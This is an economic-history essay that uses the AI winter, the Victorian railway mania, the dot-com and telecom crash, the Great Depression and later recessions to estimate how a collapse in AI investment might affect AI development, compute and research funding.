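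These systems relied on statistics. "Right" and "write" sound identical, so no analysis of the sound can tell them apart. But a program that has counted word sequences in a large body of text will have found "turn right" many times and "turn write" almost never, so it can choose between them without a hand-written rule. IBM, which did not consider this work to be AI, had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary by 1984, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied the same approach to translation, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most research on language. The dictation program that the Bakers' company released in 1997 grew out of this work.

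Neural networks had been out of favour since the late 1960s. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight that strengthens or weakens the signal. Training means adjusting the weights until the network gives the right answers. Networks with a single layer of weights could learn only a limited range of patterns. Researchers lacked a good way to train deeper ones because they couldn't easily tell which of the thousands of weights in earlier layers had caused an error in the output.

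In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that popularised backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. The computer compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats this with the next example. The method behind most of today's AI thus became widely known in the year that conference attendance peaked, and researchers continued to develop it throughout the winter.

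The first prominent success of neural networks was reading handwritten digits. Bell Labs began this work in the mid-1980s with examples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into commercial cheque-reading machines. At Carnegie Mellon, neural networks drove the successors to the DARPA-funded robot vehicle on highways, one of them at up to 62 miles an hour.

Expert systems also survived, and businesses kept using them under names such as "business logic". The US Department of Commerce estimated in 1994 that the world market for AI systems was worth about $900 million. DART, a planning program from Strategic Computing, helped the American military organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that it repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. Reis had a strong incentive to make this claim, but even a fraction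 of that saving would have been substantial.

The slump did make grants harder to get, which meant fewer places for doctoral students and young researchers, some of whom would presumably have worked on neural networks. But the boom had not helped neural networks either. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, and the elite laboratories trained their students in rules and logic. Haigh argues that AI became more varied once people lost faith in the dominant approach. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto soon after the 1986 paper, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on Star Wars, so more military money for AI might not have kept him there.

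### Compute before 2010

Epoch AI has collected estimates of the compute used to train notable AI systems since the 1950s. Until about 2010, this compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the rate of improvement in chips. The estimates show no clear pause during the winter, but they cover few systems from these decades, so a pause of several years might not show up.

Computers kept improving because businesses, scientists and households wanted them for purposes other than AI. DARPA's change of course also helped a little. By 1988 the second version of the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with about 64,000 very simple processors, could sustain at least two billion calculations a second on large problems. *ARPA and SCI* credits DARPA's spending in this period with proving that such machines could work. Modern AI also depends on splitting calculations among thousands of processors.

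This matters because neural networks had far too little compute. Hinton has said that they disappointed in the 1980s because computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small, and because the methods had some flaws. If compute doubles every 20 months, it grows about 4,000-fold in 20 years. A researcher who learned about backpropagation in 1986 would therefore have had to wait until about 2006 for enough compute, not long before neural networks took over the field.

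Funders who spent ten times as much on computers for a single system would have had the same compute about five and a half years sooner. That is a rough upper limit on the time they could have saved, and it assumes they would have backed neural networks, which very few people in 1987 would have done. They would also have needed data, which was hard to find before the web. IBM's speech researchers got their best collection, 100 million words of legal documents, only because the company had typed them up to defend itself against antitrust lawsuits.

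## The railway bubble of the 1840s and the telecom crash of 2000–2002

Because the expert systems of the 1980s disappointed buyers, their collapse is poor evidence of what happens when investors lose money on a technology that works. Railways in the 1840s and the internet in the late 1990s both worked, yet both ruined many of their investors. In both cases, construction continued for a while after share prices began to fall, and public use of the technology kept growing throughout the slump.

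### How often new technologies bring bubbles

Share prices usually boom and crash after a major innovation reaches the market. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) studied 51 innovations from 1825 to 2000 and found bubbles in the parent companies' shares in 37 cases (73%). It defined a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline, and used statistical tests to identify them. Earlier research had mostly relied on hindsight, according to the publisher's summary (INFORMS, *A study of 175 years of stock market activity*, 2018). Bubbles were larger when an innovation was radical, when the public knew a lot about it, and when it helped other industries grow, as smartphones did for apps. AI has all of these features, so a bubble in AI shares would be ordinary.

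But this definition is loose, because a share price can rise on good news and fall on bad news without ever being far above what later earnings would justify. The companies' shares beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble, which suggests that much of the original excitement was reasonable. The sample also leaves out innovations that failed or that only private companies sold, so 73% is not the chance that any given new technology will have a bubble.

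Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, applied a stricter test to 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970. They called a boom and bust a bubble only if many inexperienced investors were arriving, encouraged by a popular story about the technology. The laser and polyester had no boom and bust. For a bubble to form, the public must also be able to buy shares in companies that depend on the innovation. In Cleveland, a few wealthy locals paid for the first electric arc lamps and held on to their shares. In London, where small investors could trade easily, the same lamps set off a bubble in 1882.

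The London bubble may also have held electric lighting back. After it burst, Parliament passed a law, with the gas companies' support, that slowed the technology's spread. London went without electric light well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it. The gas companies would presumably have lobbied anyway, but angry investors made their job easier. A crash in AI shares could similarly lead to laws that slow AI, even if developers still had plenty of money.

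### British railways

British investors had already been through a railway mania in the mid-1830s. Share prices collapsed early, but investors kept funding the railways, and by 1843 those who had kept their shares were earning more than government bonds paid. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, thinks the 1830s mania may be the only gigantic investment mania that ever succeeded. Investors learned from it to be patient when railway shares fell.

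A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Share prices had already peaked in August 1845, and by April 1850 they had fallen 66%, according to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015). The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* puts the average fall at 85%, probably because the two figures cover different companies. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that fell from £120 to £20, while Charles Darwin's, in a larger company, lost about 55%.

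While shares fell, spending on construction rose. It came to 5.7% of Britain's national income in 1846 and 6.7% in 1847, then fell to 4.7% in 1848. At the peak, railways employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers. New lines took even longer to open, as the mileage figures in Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012) show:

| Year | Miles in service | Miles added in the year | Revenue per mile |
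|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | – | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,536 | 296 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 3,142 | 606 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 803 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 1,182 | £2,560 |
| 1849 | 5,996 | 869 | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 625 | £2,080 |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 269 | £2,220 |

Spending therefore peaked about two years after share prices, and openings about three years after. Low share prices in 1848 were a misleading guide to railway building, because more track opened that year than in any year before. Openings did not fall below their 1845 level until 1851.

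Part of the lag was the time it takes to build a railway. Companies usually needed about a year after Parliament's approval to start work and several more years to finish. They had also arranged much of their funding in advance. An investor might put down £1 for a £20 share and owe the other £19 whenever the directors called for it. Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) explains that once a company had spent a lot on a line, shareholders preferred completing it for a small return to abandoning it and getting nothing.

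Competition kept the established companies building too. Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The railways might have done best if none had expanded, but a company that stood still would have lost traffic to rivals that expanded. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made a similar case for spending on AI when he said that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* reports.

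Investors lost money mainly because the forecasts were wrong. Promoters promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost. The new lines cost 50–100% more than promised and mostly earned £1,000–1,500 a mile. At the midpoints of those ranges, a year's revenue was less than 4% of the cost, before the company paid for coal or wages. Some directors also committed fraud, most famously George Hudson, the "Railway King", but Odlyzko argues that honest companies did badly too.

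Railway revenue kept growing during one of the worst crashes in British history. Multiplying the miles in service by the revenue per mile gives a total of about £8.8 million in 1845 and £15.3 million in 1851, an increase of roughly three quarters. The track grew faster, nearly tripling in length.

The crash eventually slowed building severely. In 1850 Parliament authorised only 8 miles of new line. Companies built about 4,000 of the 8,000 miles that Parliament had approved during the mania, and Britain did not reach 20,000 miles of railway until around 1920. It is hard to know how many of the unbuilt lines were worth building. Campbell and Turner removed each stretch of line from a map and checked whether passengers could still make their journeys by rail. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no alternative. By 1850, only 18% of those stretches had none, though some of the alternatives were roundabout.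 The new lines also tended to serve less populous districts. Many of the best routes already had a railway, so building would probably have slowed even if share prices had held up.

Some dispute that this was a bubble. *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* found that in every week of the period, differences in dividends, growth and risk explained why some shares cost more than others, with no significant difference between railways and other companies. This is good evidence that investors weren't choosing shares at random, but weaker evidence that they valued the industry correctly, because prices can be consistent with one another even when everybody relies on the same mistaken forecast of traffic.

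Economists also disagree about how much the crash hurt everyone else. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, says that a burst bubble has limited effects if banks have stayed out of it, as they did in the 1840s. According to the Daily Star, however, the mania contributed to the banking crisis of 1847. Poor harvests and expensive food imports also contributed to that crisis.

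The railway bubble is better evidence about how a crash might affect the building of AI infrastructure than about how it might affect invention. Miles of track measure how much of a technology was installed, and the nearest AI equivalent is the installed stock of compute. Adding track did not in itself make railway technology more advanced, but AI developers use additional compute to make better systems. A pause in building could therefore harm AI progress more than it harmed the development of the steam engine.

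### The dot-com and telecom crash

The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 on 10 March 2000. By 23 September 2002 it had fallen 77%, to 1,185, and investors had lost $4.4 trillion. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that the index, adjusted for inflation, did not return to its peak until January 2018. An index of 400 internet companies lost 80% in nine months.

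Many of these companies owned very little. The online shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion in early 2000, more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, even though Toys "R" Us took in as much money in a day as eToys did in a year. eToys shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and the company closed in March 2001.

The telecom companies, which were building the physical network, spent far more. The Los Angeles Times (2002) put the industry's capital expenditure between 1996 and 2001 at more than $444 billion. Start-ups raised another $49 billion from venture capitalists and share sales.

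Telecom spending also outlasted the peak in share prices, though by much less than railway spending had. Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* explains that telecom companies could see business slowing in 2000 but had signed two- to three-year contracts to complete their networks. They finished most of that work in 2001, when they still spent $77 billion. Local telephone companies then cut their capital spending to about half of its 2000 peak, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

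How the companies raised their money probably explains the difference. Railway shareholders had promised to pay in instalments, while telecom companies depended heavily on loans, and a lender can refuse the next loan at once. The Los Angeles Times put the industry's debt at $306 billion in 2000, while the Economic Policy Institute reports that it grew by nearly $1 trillion during the slump. Equipment makers had also lent money to their customers. When those customers failed, the makers lost both the loans and future orders. If this is right, companies that build AI data centres with borrowed money would stop sooner than those that use their own profits.

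Venture funding for American start-ups fell even faster, from roughly $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2002. Venture-backed start-ups tend to patent less in recessions.

Global Crossing, which owned 165,000 kilometres of fibre connecting 200 cities, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. Its shares had fallen from $65 to 30 cents, according to Caslon Analytics. WorldCom, a long-distance carrier that had hidden its losses through fraud, went bankrupt that July, in the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. The September 2001 attacks hurt the industry only briefly, and the Dallas Fed notes that telecom lay-offs were already widespread before them. Telecom service companies shed nearly 193,000 American jobs between January 2000 and November 2003.

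### Unused fibre and rising traffic

In June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, Deseret News reported. Some of the rest was sensible spare capacity, because digging a trench costs much more than the glass, so companies lay extra strands while it is open. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, so each strand could carry far more data. The telecom company Qwest said that making fibre work cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*), so a company with unused fibre had paid for only a third to a half of a working connection.

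Internet traffic kept growing through the crash, and in the United States it roughly doubled each year. But people in the industry had repeated a claim that it doubled every 100 days, which is more than 12-fold growth a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles annually grows eightfold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold. Several companies that built for the faster rate went bankrupt even though traffic was still growing quickly.

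The number of people online worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. In the United States, high-speed connections nearly tripled, from about 7 million at the end of 2000 to about 20 million two years later. This growth mattered more than new long-distance fibre because, according to Deseret News, there was a glut of long-distance capacity and a shortage of fast local connections. The crash probably did some harm to local service. NorthPoint, a start-up that sold fast connections over telephone lines, shut down its network in March 2001 and left about 100,000 customers without service. Other companies eventually connected them, but fewer competitors remained to keep prices down.

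Some of the best-known internet companies grew during the slump. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) observes that after the crash Google and Facebook made large profits by matching advertisements to what people searched for or shared. Both could build on the existing internet, because the users and cheap capacity they needed remained.

### The research laboratories

The telecom crash did lasting damage to industrial research. Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor and developed much of the theory behind digital communication, belonged to the equipment maker Lucent. Lucent employed more than 100,000 people in 2000 and about 35,000 in 2003, and it cut its research and development budget by more than half. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined company withdrew from basic physics research. The American government's breakup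 of AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984 also contributed, because the monopoly's profits had funded Bell Labs. Lucent's boom delayed cuts that were likely to come even without the crash.

AI research lost a laboratory too. When AT&T created Lucent in 1996, it kept part of Bell Labs, including the group whose neural networks read handwritten digits. It cut this research heavily in the early 2000s. Yann LeCun, who led the group, left in 2002, as did Vladimir Vapnik, the co-inventor of another important machine learning method. The cuts may have helped neural network research, because LeCun had spent much of the late 1990s on compressing scanned documents and returned to neural networks after he left, first at the Japanese company NEC and from 2003 at New York University. He might have returned to them at AT&T anyway, but the laboratory's closure did not end its researchers' work.

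A study of more than a million patents also suggests that speculation adds little to invention. The researchers compared public companies' patents from 1926 to 2010 with the companies' market values, and found that speculation did not significantly change the number or quality of patents, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A stock market boom can give a company more money without quickly making its engineers more inventive. If so, a crash should reduce invention less than it reduces funding. However, patents are a poor measure of basic research, the kind that Bell Labs lost, and the study did not cover start-ups without public shares.

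### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that crashes like these are a regular stage in the life of a technology. She identified five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century. According to a summary by the investment firm Alhambra Partners, each revolution begins with an installation period, when financiers pour money into the new technology, cautiously at first and then in a frenzy. They build far more infrastructure than anyone can yet use profitably, and a crash usually follows. After this turning point comes the deployment period, when established businesses take over from financiers, and the technology becomes cheap and spreads through the rest of the economy.

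The internet fits this fairly well. Companies laid too much fibre in the 1990s, and businesses worked out how to use it in the 2000s. Quinn and John Turner make the related argument in *The bubble triangle* that bubbles can pay for projects that sensible investors would refuse. The venture capitalist William Janeway believes that several useful technologies would not have existed without bubbles. Sensible investors might refuse because, as Harford explains, competitors copy a successful invention and most of its value goes to customers. An investment may therefore benefit the public even if the investor loses everything. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001.

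But the dates don't fit Perez's theory well. Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and it isn't obvious why the second should be the turning point. Passenger and freight traffic was also growing before the crash, and it kept growing during and after it. The internet's turning point is just as hard to place. Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one turning point, which shows how easily the theory can be adjusted after the event. Alhambra Partners stretches the pattern further by including the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when investors mostly traded securities and built almost nothing.

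Five revolutions are also too few to show that crashes help technologies spread. Deployment may take decades regardless, with a crash along the way because investors are impatient. Goldfarb and Kirsch's examples of innovations without bubbles suggest this, since they include lasers, which still spread through industry. Some installed technologies also never recover after a crash. American canals, for example, were made redundant by the railways within a few decades, according to EconoFact.

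Even if Perez is right, her theory gives no clear forecast for AI. If AI is a revolution of its own, it is still in the installation period and a crash probably lies ahead, with the best years after it. If AI is a late part of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, its turning point has already passed. The theory also deals mainly with how a technology spreads, and much less with how quickly the best systems improve, which a shortage of money would be most likely to affect.

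### What a crash leaves behind

People who think a bubble can be good for society usually point to the assets that survive it. Harford gives the short version of the railway story, in which investors lost their shirts but Britain got its railways. Quinn is less impressed. He argues that a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network, while much of continental Europe planned its lines centrally, and that the bad design has caused problems ever since. Even so, Britain could go on using its railways for well over a century. AI assets vary much more in how long they last:

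| Asset | Approximate working life | Possible use after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Railway embankments and tunnels | More than 100 years | Trains on the same route |
| Optical fibre in the ground | 20–40 years | Any data, with new electronics at each end |
| Long-distance power lines | 40 years or more | Any electricity customer |
| Data-centre buildings | 20–40 years | Other computing, if the site suits it |
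| AI chips | 5–6 years in most large companies' accounts | AI work, while the income covers the power bill |

The last figure comes from depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years a company expects to use it. If a chip costs $30,000 and the company expects to use it for six years, it records a cost of $5,000 a year. If the chip lasts only three years, the true cost is $10,000 a year and the company has been overstating its profits. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over as long as six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, and gave the fast pace of AI development as a reason.

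Critics think these periods are too long. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who argues that AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years because better chips appear and heavy use wears them out. He also doubts that a crash would help newcomers the way cheap fibre did, because a start-up with three-year-old chips would be competing against large companies that could afford new ones.

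Both points are reasonable, but a crash would change how long a chip is worth keeping. A company that has bought a chip should run it for as long as the income covers electricity and upkeep, just as the Victorians finished railways that could never repay their cost. Owners retire working chips early mainly when newer ones could make better use of the same power and space. After a crash, they would buy fewer new chips and probably have spare power, so they would tend to keep old chips longer. But a glut would also lower the price of computing, and the least efficient chips might no longer earn enough to cover their electricity.

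The AI industry has also grown so quickly that most of its chips are new. If capacity has grown 2.6-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured, for three years, about 94% of it is less than three years old (1 − 1/2.6³). If everyone stopped buying chips tomorrow, 94% of today's capacity would still be running three years from now if chips lasted six years, and about 62% if they lasted four. A complete stop would also be much worse than the railway or telecom crash, since railway openings fell by 77% between 1848 and 1851 and local telephone companies cut their spending by about half. A crash in AI investment would therefore be unlikely to leave people without the AI they already use, though developers who wanted to train much larger systems would still lack the new chips they needed.

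Fibre networks, like AI data centres, combine durable and short-lived parts. The glass lasts for decades, but the electronics at each end need replacing much sooner. A data centre's building and power connection similarly outlast the equipment inside. The short-lived share is larger for AI, because chips and the equipment around them make up most of the cost. Some of the durable part may also be in the wrong place for other uses. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that much of the local power equipment built for data centres would probably be unnecessary if they closed, while long-distance power lines would be useful to other customers.

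Unlike a railway's track and trains, a trained AI model is a file that never wears out and that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing, though better models may make it obsolete. If the developer has published the model for download, people can go on using and improving it after the developer goes bankrupt. A private model would remain in use only if somebody bought it from the creditors and paid to run it.

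## Innovation during the Great Depression

The railway and telecom crashes did most of their damage in one industry each, but the Great Depression hit almost every industry, so it is a good test of whether a bad economy slows technology. American output fell by 26%, nearly a third of the country's banks suspended business, and more than a fifth of workers were unemployed at the worst point. Productivity still grew quickly, and the economic historian Alexander Field thinks the 1930s were the best years on record for American technology. Inventors who worked on their own fared much worse.

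### Field's calculation

*The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) argues that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any other period of similar length. Its main evidence is multifactor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists often use this measure as a rough guide to technological advance, because a factory that makes more goods with the same workers and machines has probably found a better way of working.

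Nobody can observe multifactor productivity directly. Economists calculate its growth as whatever remains after they have accounted for labour and capital:

growth in productivity = growth in output − (0.7 × growth in labour) − (0.3 × growth in capital)

The weights are roughly the shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital. They hardly matter for 1929–41, because private businesses used about the same amount of labour and capital at the end as at the beginning. The businesses' output rose 33–40%, according to passages from Field's later book quoted by Econlib (2011). With no growth in inputs, all of that increase counts as productivity growth, which comes to 2.4–2.8% a year. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, Field (2018) put output growth at 2.87% a year and input growth at 0.07%, which leaves 2.80% for productivity growth.

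The result depends a lot on the end year. Productivity rises in booms and falls in recessions, partly because a half-idle factory still has all its machines and some of its staff. Field therefore compares years in which the economy was close to full capacity. John Kendrick, whose figures Field used in 2003, stopped at 1937, when 14.3% of workers had no job. He found that productivity grew by 1.6% a year, down from 2% in the 1920s. Field continued to 1941 and got 2.27%. Unemployment still averaged 9.9% in 1941, so even this may understate the gain. The country was already rearming, but by the end of 1941 it had done only 2.5% of its military spending for 1941–45, which was probably too little to teach manufacturers much.

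### Lower estimates

Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) reports much slower productivity growth in the 1930s, about 1.8% a year (Field's reading of a chart), and about 3.4% in the 1940s. Field objects that Gordon measured growth between census years. Unemployment was still close to 15% in 1940, so Gordon's period for the 1930s ends in a slump, and the recovery of 1941 counts towards the 1940s.

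The choice of years can't easily explain the whole gap. By Field's figures, output grew 2.70% a year between 1930 and 1940, only slightly slower than between 1929 and 1941. Gordon probably also counted more growth in labour and capital than Field did. In earlier work he assumed that businesses keep old buildings and machines longer when they are investing little, which raises estimated capital and so lowers estimated productivity. Field replied that old equipment does less work, citing the 1959 Chevrolets still running in Havana.

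Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimated that productivity grew by 1.86% a year over the same years Field studied, compared with his 2.27%. One reason their figure is lower is that they made a larger allowance for education. If workers have had more schooling, an hour of their time counts as more labour, so less of the growth in output is counted as productivity growth. They estimated that the quality of American labour rose by about 0.8% a year from 1899 to 1941, while Kendrick's estimate was about 0.3%. Multiplying the extra half point by labour's weight of 0.7 gives 0.35 points, enough to lower Field's figure to about 1.9%. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer also found that productivity grew faster in both 1948–60 (1.98%) and 1960–73 (2.21%).

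Field may therefore be wrong that the Depression years set a record for productivity growth. Even on the lower estimate, though, growth in those years was faster than the 1899–1941 average, which Bakker and colleagues put at 1.3% a year.

### Where the gains came from

Manufacturing improved more slowly than it had in the 1920s, while several other industries sped up. Field's two papers give these annual growth rates of multifactor productivity:

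| Industry | 1919–29 | 1929–41 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 5.12% | 3.25% |
| Electric utilities | 2.51% | 5.55% |
| Railways | 1.63% | 2.91% |
| Telephones | 1.60% | 2.01% |
| Whole private economy | 1.97% | 2.27% |

*The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) gives three main causes. The first is the electrification of factories. Nineteenth-century factories drove their machines through overhead shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own small electric motor, owners could move to single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work.

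The second cause is research and development. American manufacturers employed 6,274 people in research in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Some of the increase between 1927 and 1933 may have come before the crash, but the increase after 1933 came during seven more years of very high unemployment. Companies opened 73 laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, up from 66 a year between 1919 and 1928. DuPont developed nylon and Teflon, and Philo Farnsworth worked on electronic television with money from venture capitalists. Many of the companies that did the most research, including DuPont, AT&T, IBM and General Electric, were profitable again well before the war.

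The third factor is public works. Governments built the Hoover Dam, hundreds of city airports and the first controlled-access highways. The value of the country's streets and highways rose from 6.5% of the value of all private capital in 1929 to 10.7% in 1941. Better roads helped haulage firms and shops do more with the same staff and vehicles. The calculation counts only private capital, so it includes this benefit in productivity. Part of the technological progress that Field measured is therefore a return on public investment.

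Productivity also depends more on how widely businesses use a technology than on how good the best version is, so it is more comparable to AI adoption than to AI progress. As some evidence about invention itself, Field cites three historians' lists of major innovations, all of which peak in the 1930s. Such lists depend on each historian's judgement of what was major, but the similarity of the three makes the result somewhat more credible.

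### Did the Depression cause any of it?

Field attributes many of these advances to luck and to company laboratories that happened to mature in these years, and he does not think the Depression caused most of them. He explains the Depression mainly by a collapse in demand, which could happen while engineers continued to find better ways of making things.

Some of the important work of the 1930s was applying or finishing what had begun in the 1920s boom. Factories had made most of the change to electric power in the 1920s. Farnsworth transmitted his first electronic television picture in 1927, and DuPont hired Wallace Carothers, who led the work on nylon, in 1928. But Teflon was not invented until 1938, and companies would probably not have hired so many researchers if they had only wanted to use old inventions.

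The Depression pushed the railways to improve. They had little money for new equipment, so managers looked for ways to get more out of what they already owned, and productivity grew faster even as capital shrank. Unemployment also gave governments a reason to pay for public works such as roads, but the stock of roads grew more slowly during 1929–41 (4.3% a year) than in the late 1920s (6% a year).

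A depression can also raise productivity without any new technology, if employers dismiss their least skilled workers first and the least efficient factories close. Timothy Bresnahan and Daniel Raff found that the least efficient car factories did close. Field answers that employment had largely recovered by 1941, so most of this effect should have disappeared by then.

These national figures can't show how much more Americans would have invented without the Depression. Economists have got closer to an answer by comparing places where banks failed with places where they survived.

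### Independent inventors and failed banks

In the 1920s, about 70% of American patents went to independent inventors rather than companies. These inventors used their own savings or found wealthy backers nearby. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) examined share offers by young technology companies in Illinois and found that 66% of the traceable early investors lived in the same city as the company.

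For their main analysis, they assigned about 1.4 million patents from 1910 to 1949 to the counties where the inventors lived. They counted a county as hard hit if at least one of its banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, which happened in 71% of counties. They then compared the change in patents in these counties with the change in other counties of the same state. Suppose independent patents fell by 48% in the hard-hit counties and by 40% in the others. The hard-hit counties would then have 52 patents for every 100 they had before, about 13% fewer than the 60 they would have had if their patents had also fallen by 40%.

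The real shortfall was also 13%. The two groups of counties had followed similar trends before 1930, which makes it less likely that the hard-hit counties were already declining for some other reason. The gap lasted into the 1990s and averaged nearly 20% over those 70 years.

A lack of funding seems to have hurt independent inventors more than weak demand did. They patented less in the counties where land prices fell furthest, which left local investors poorer, while high unemployment and falling retail sales made no clear difference. The unemployment figures come from 1937, though, after the worst of the crisis. Inventors could sell a patent to a buyer in another state, but they had to raise money close to home. Banks rarely lent to inventors directly but did introduce them to their own rich customers, and inventors lost those connections when a bank failed.

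Large companies in the hard-hit counties increased their patents by about 6% relative to large companies elsewhere, while new companies' patents fell by about 3%. Total patents in the hard-hit counties still fell by roughly 10%, so the large companies made up for only part of the loss.

Some inventors moved into company jobs. Those who had worked independently in the 1920s were 2–2.5 percentage points more likely to patent mainly for companies in the 1930s if they lived in a badly hit county. The effect is small, and the sample includes only people who continued to patent, so it can't show how many gave up. Independent patenting fell most among young people and first-time inventors. These groups also had the largest increases in patenting at big companies, which suggests that some people who would have worked alone took a job instead.

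Judging by citations from later patents, the missing patents were mostly minor. Independent inventors in the hard-hit counties filed fewer patents, but these received more citations on average, so the total number of citations hardly changed. However, one version of the analysis found a fall in the most cited patents too. Citations also can't measure the value of ideas that inventors never had the money to develop.

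Nationally, independent inventors' patents fell from 227,000 in the 1920s to 133,000 in the 1930s, while company patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000. Total patents fell by a fifth, yet productivity grew quickly in the 1930s. These could both happen if most of the lost inventions were unimportant and large companies were getting better at using the rest. Companies were already overtaking individuals because technology was becoming more complicated and expensive, and Babina and colleagues conclude that the Depression sped up this shift.

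### Companies with research laboratories

Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas found in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?* (2014) that bank failures reduced innovation at companies with their own laboratories, but the effect was fairly small and fell mostly on industries that relied heavily on outside finance. Established companies generally paid for research out of their own profits, and those with laboratories did only a small share of the country's borrowing. Many companies with laboratories also operated in places where the banks had held up or in industries that needed less capital, which limited the damage to innovation nationally.

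Later evidence from Britain is similar. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *How bank shocks affect the innovation activity of UK firms* describes research in which innovation fell at small and medium-sized firms when their bank was in trouble, but hardly changed at large firms. This is probably because large firms could use their own cash or raise money from investors.

### Which AI developers are most exposed

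A credit crisis is most likely to hurt people who need new outside funding and have no track record to show investors. Babina and colleagues compare the independent inventors of the 1920s to modern technology start-ups, and the comparison fits young AI companies well. Venture capitalists are less tied to one town than the investors of 1929 were, so a local bank failure would matter less. But founders couldn't escape a national shortage of venture capital by moving.

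Hyperscalers such as Google are more like DuPont or General Electric because they make large profits from other products, though they now borrow as well. Neoclouds most resemble the industries in which Nanda and Nicholas found the most harm. If lenders withdrew from neoclouds, the developers that rent their compute would also be hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic are between these two groups. They have well-known researchers and many paying customers, but have relied on outside investors to fund their growth.

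The large companies could again hire many of the people who lost their funding, but this would save less of the research than it did in the 1930s, because AI research needs far more capital. A chemist who joined DuPont needed a salary and a laboratory bench, whereas an AI researcher who joins Google also needs a share of its chips. If Google had cut its chip orders in the same crisis, the new researcher would compete with existing staff for the remaining compute.

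## The recessions and market falls of 2008 to 2022

The financial crisis of 2008, the pandemic of 2020 and the fall in technology shares in 2022 all came while today's AI was being developed, and none of them clearly slowed the improvement of the best systems. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because AI cost so little in those years that its funders had little reason to cut it. Economists who have studied modern recessions find that research in general usually suffers, though less than most other investment.

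### Why companies cut research in recessions

In theory, companies should do more research in a recession. Suppose an engineer who helps with production earns a company $1,000 a day in a boom and $600 in a recession. Moving the engineer to research costs the company $400 a day less in the recession. A good idea is still worth nearly as much, because the company will use it for years. Economists associate this argument with Joseph Schumpeter, who thought downturns helped long-run growth.

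Company research is mostly procyclical, meaning that it rises in booms and falls in recessions. *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending* (Barlevy, 2005) looked at American industry from 1954 to 2002 and found that research spending or the number of research staff weakened in almost every recession year.

One explanation is a shortage of credit. A company pays its researchers now and may wait years for a return, and in a recession it has less cash and finds it harder to borrow. Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, using data on 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms with easy access to credit spent more on research in bad times, as Schumpeter's argument predicts. Firms with tight credit spent less, but only in industries that relied heavily on outside finance or had few physical assets.

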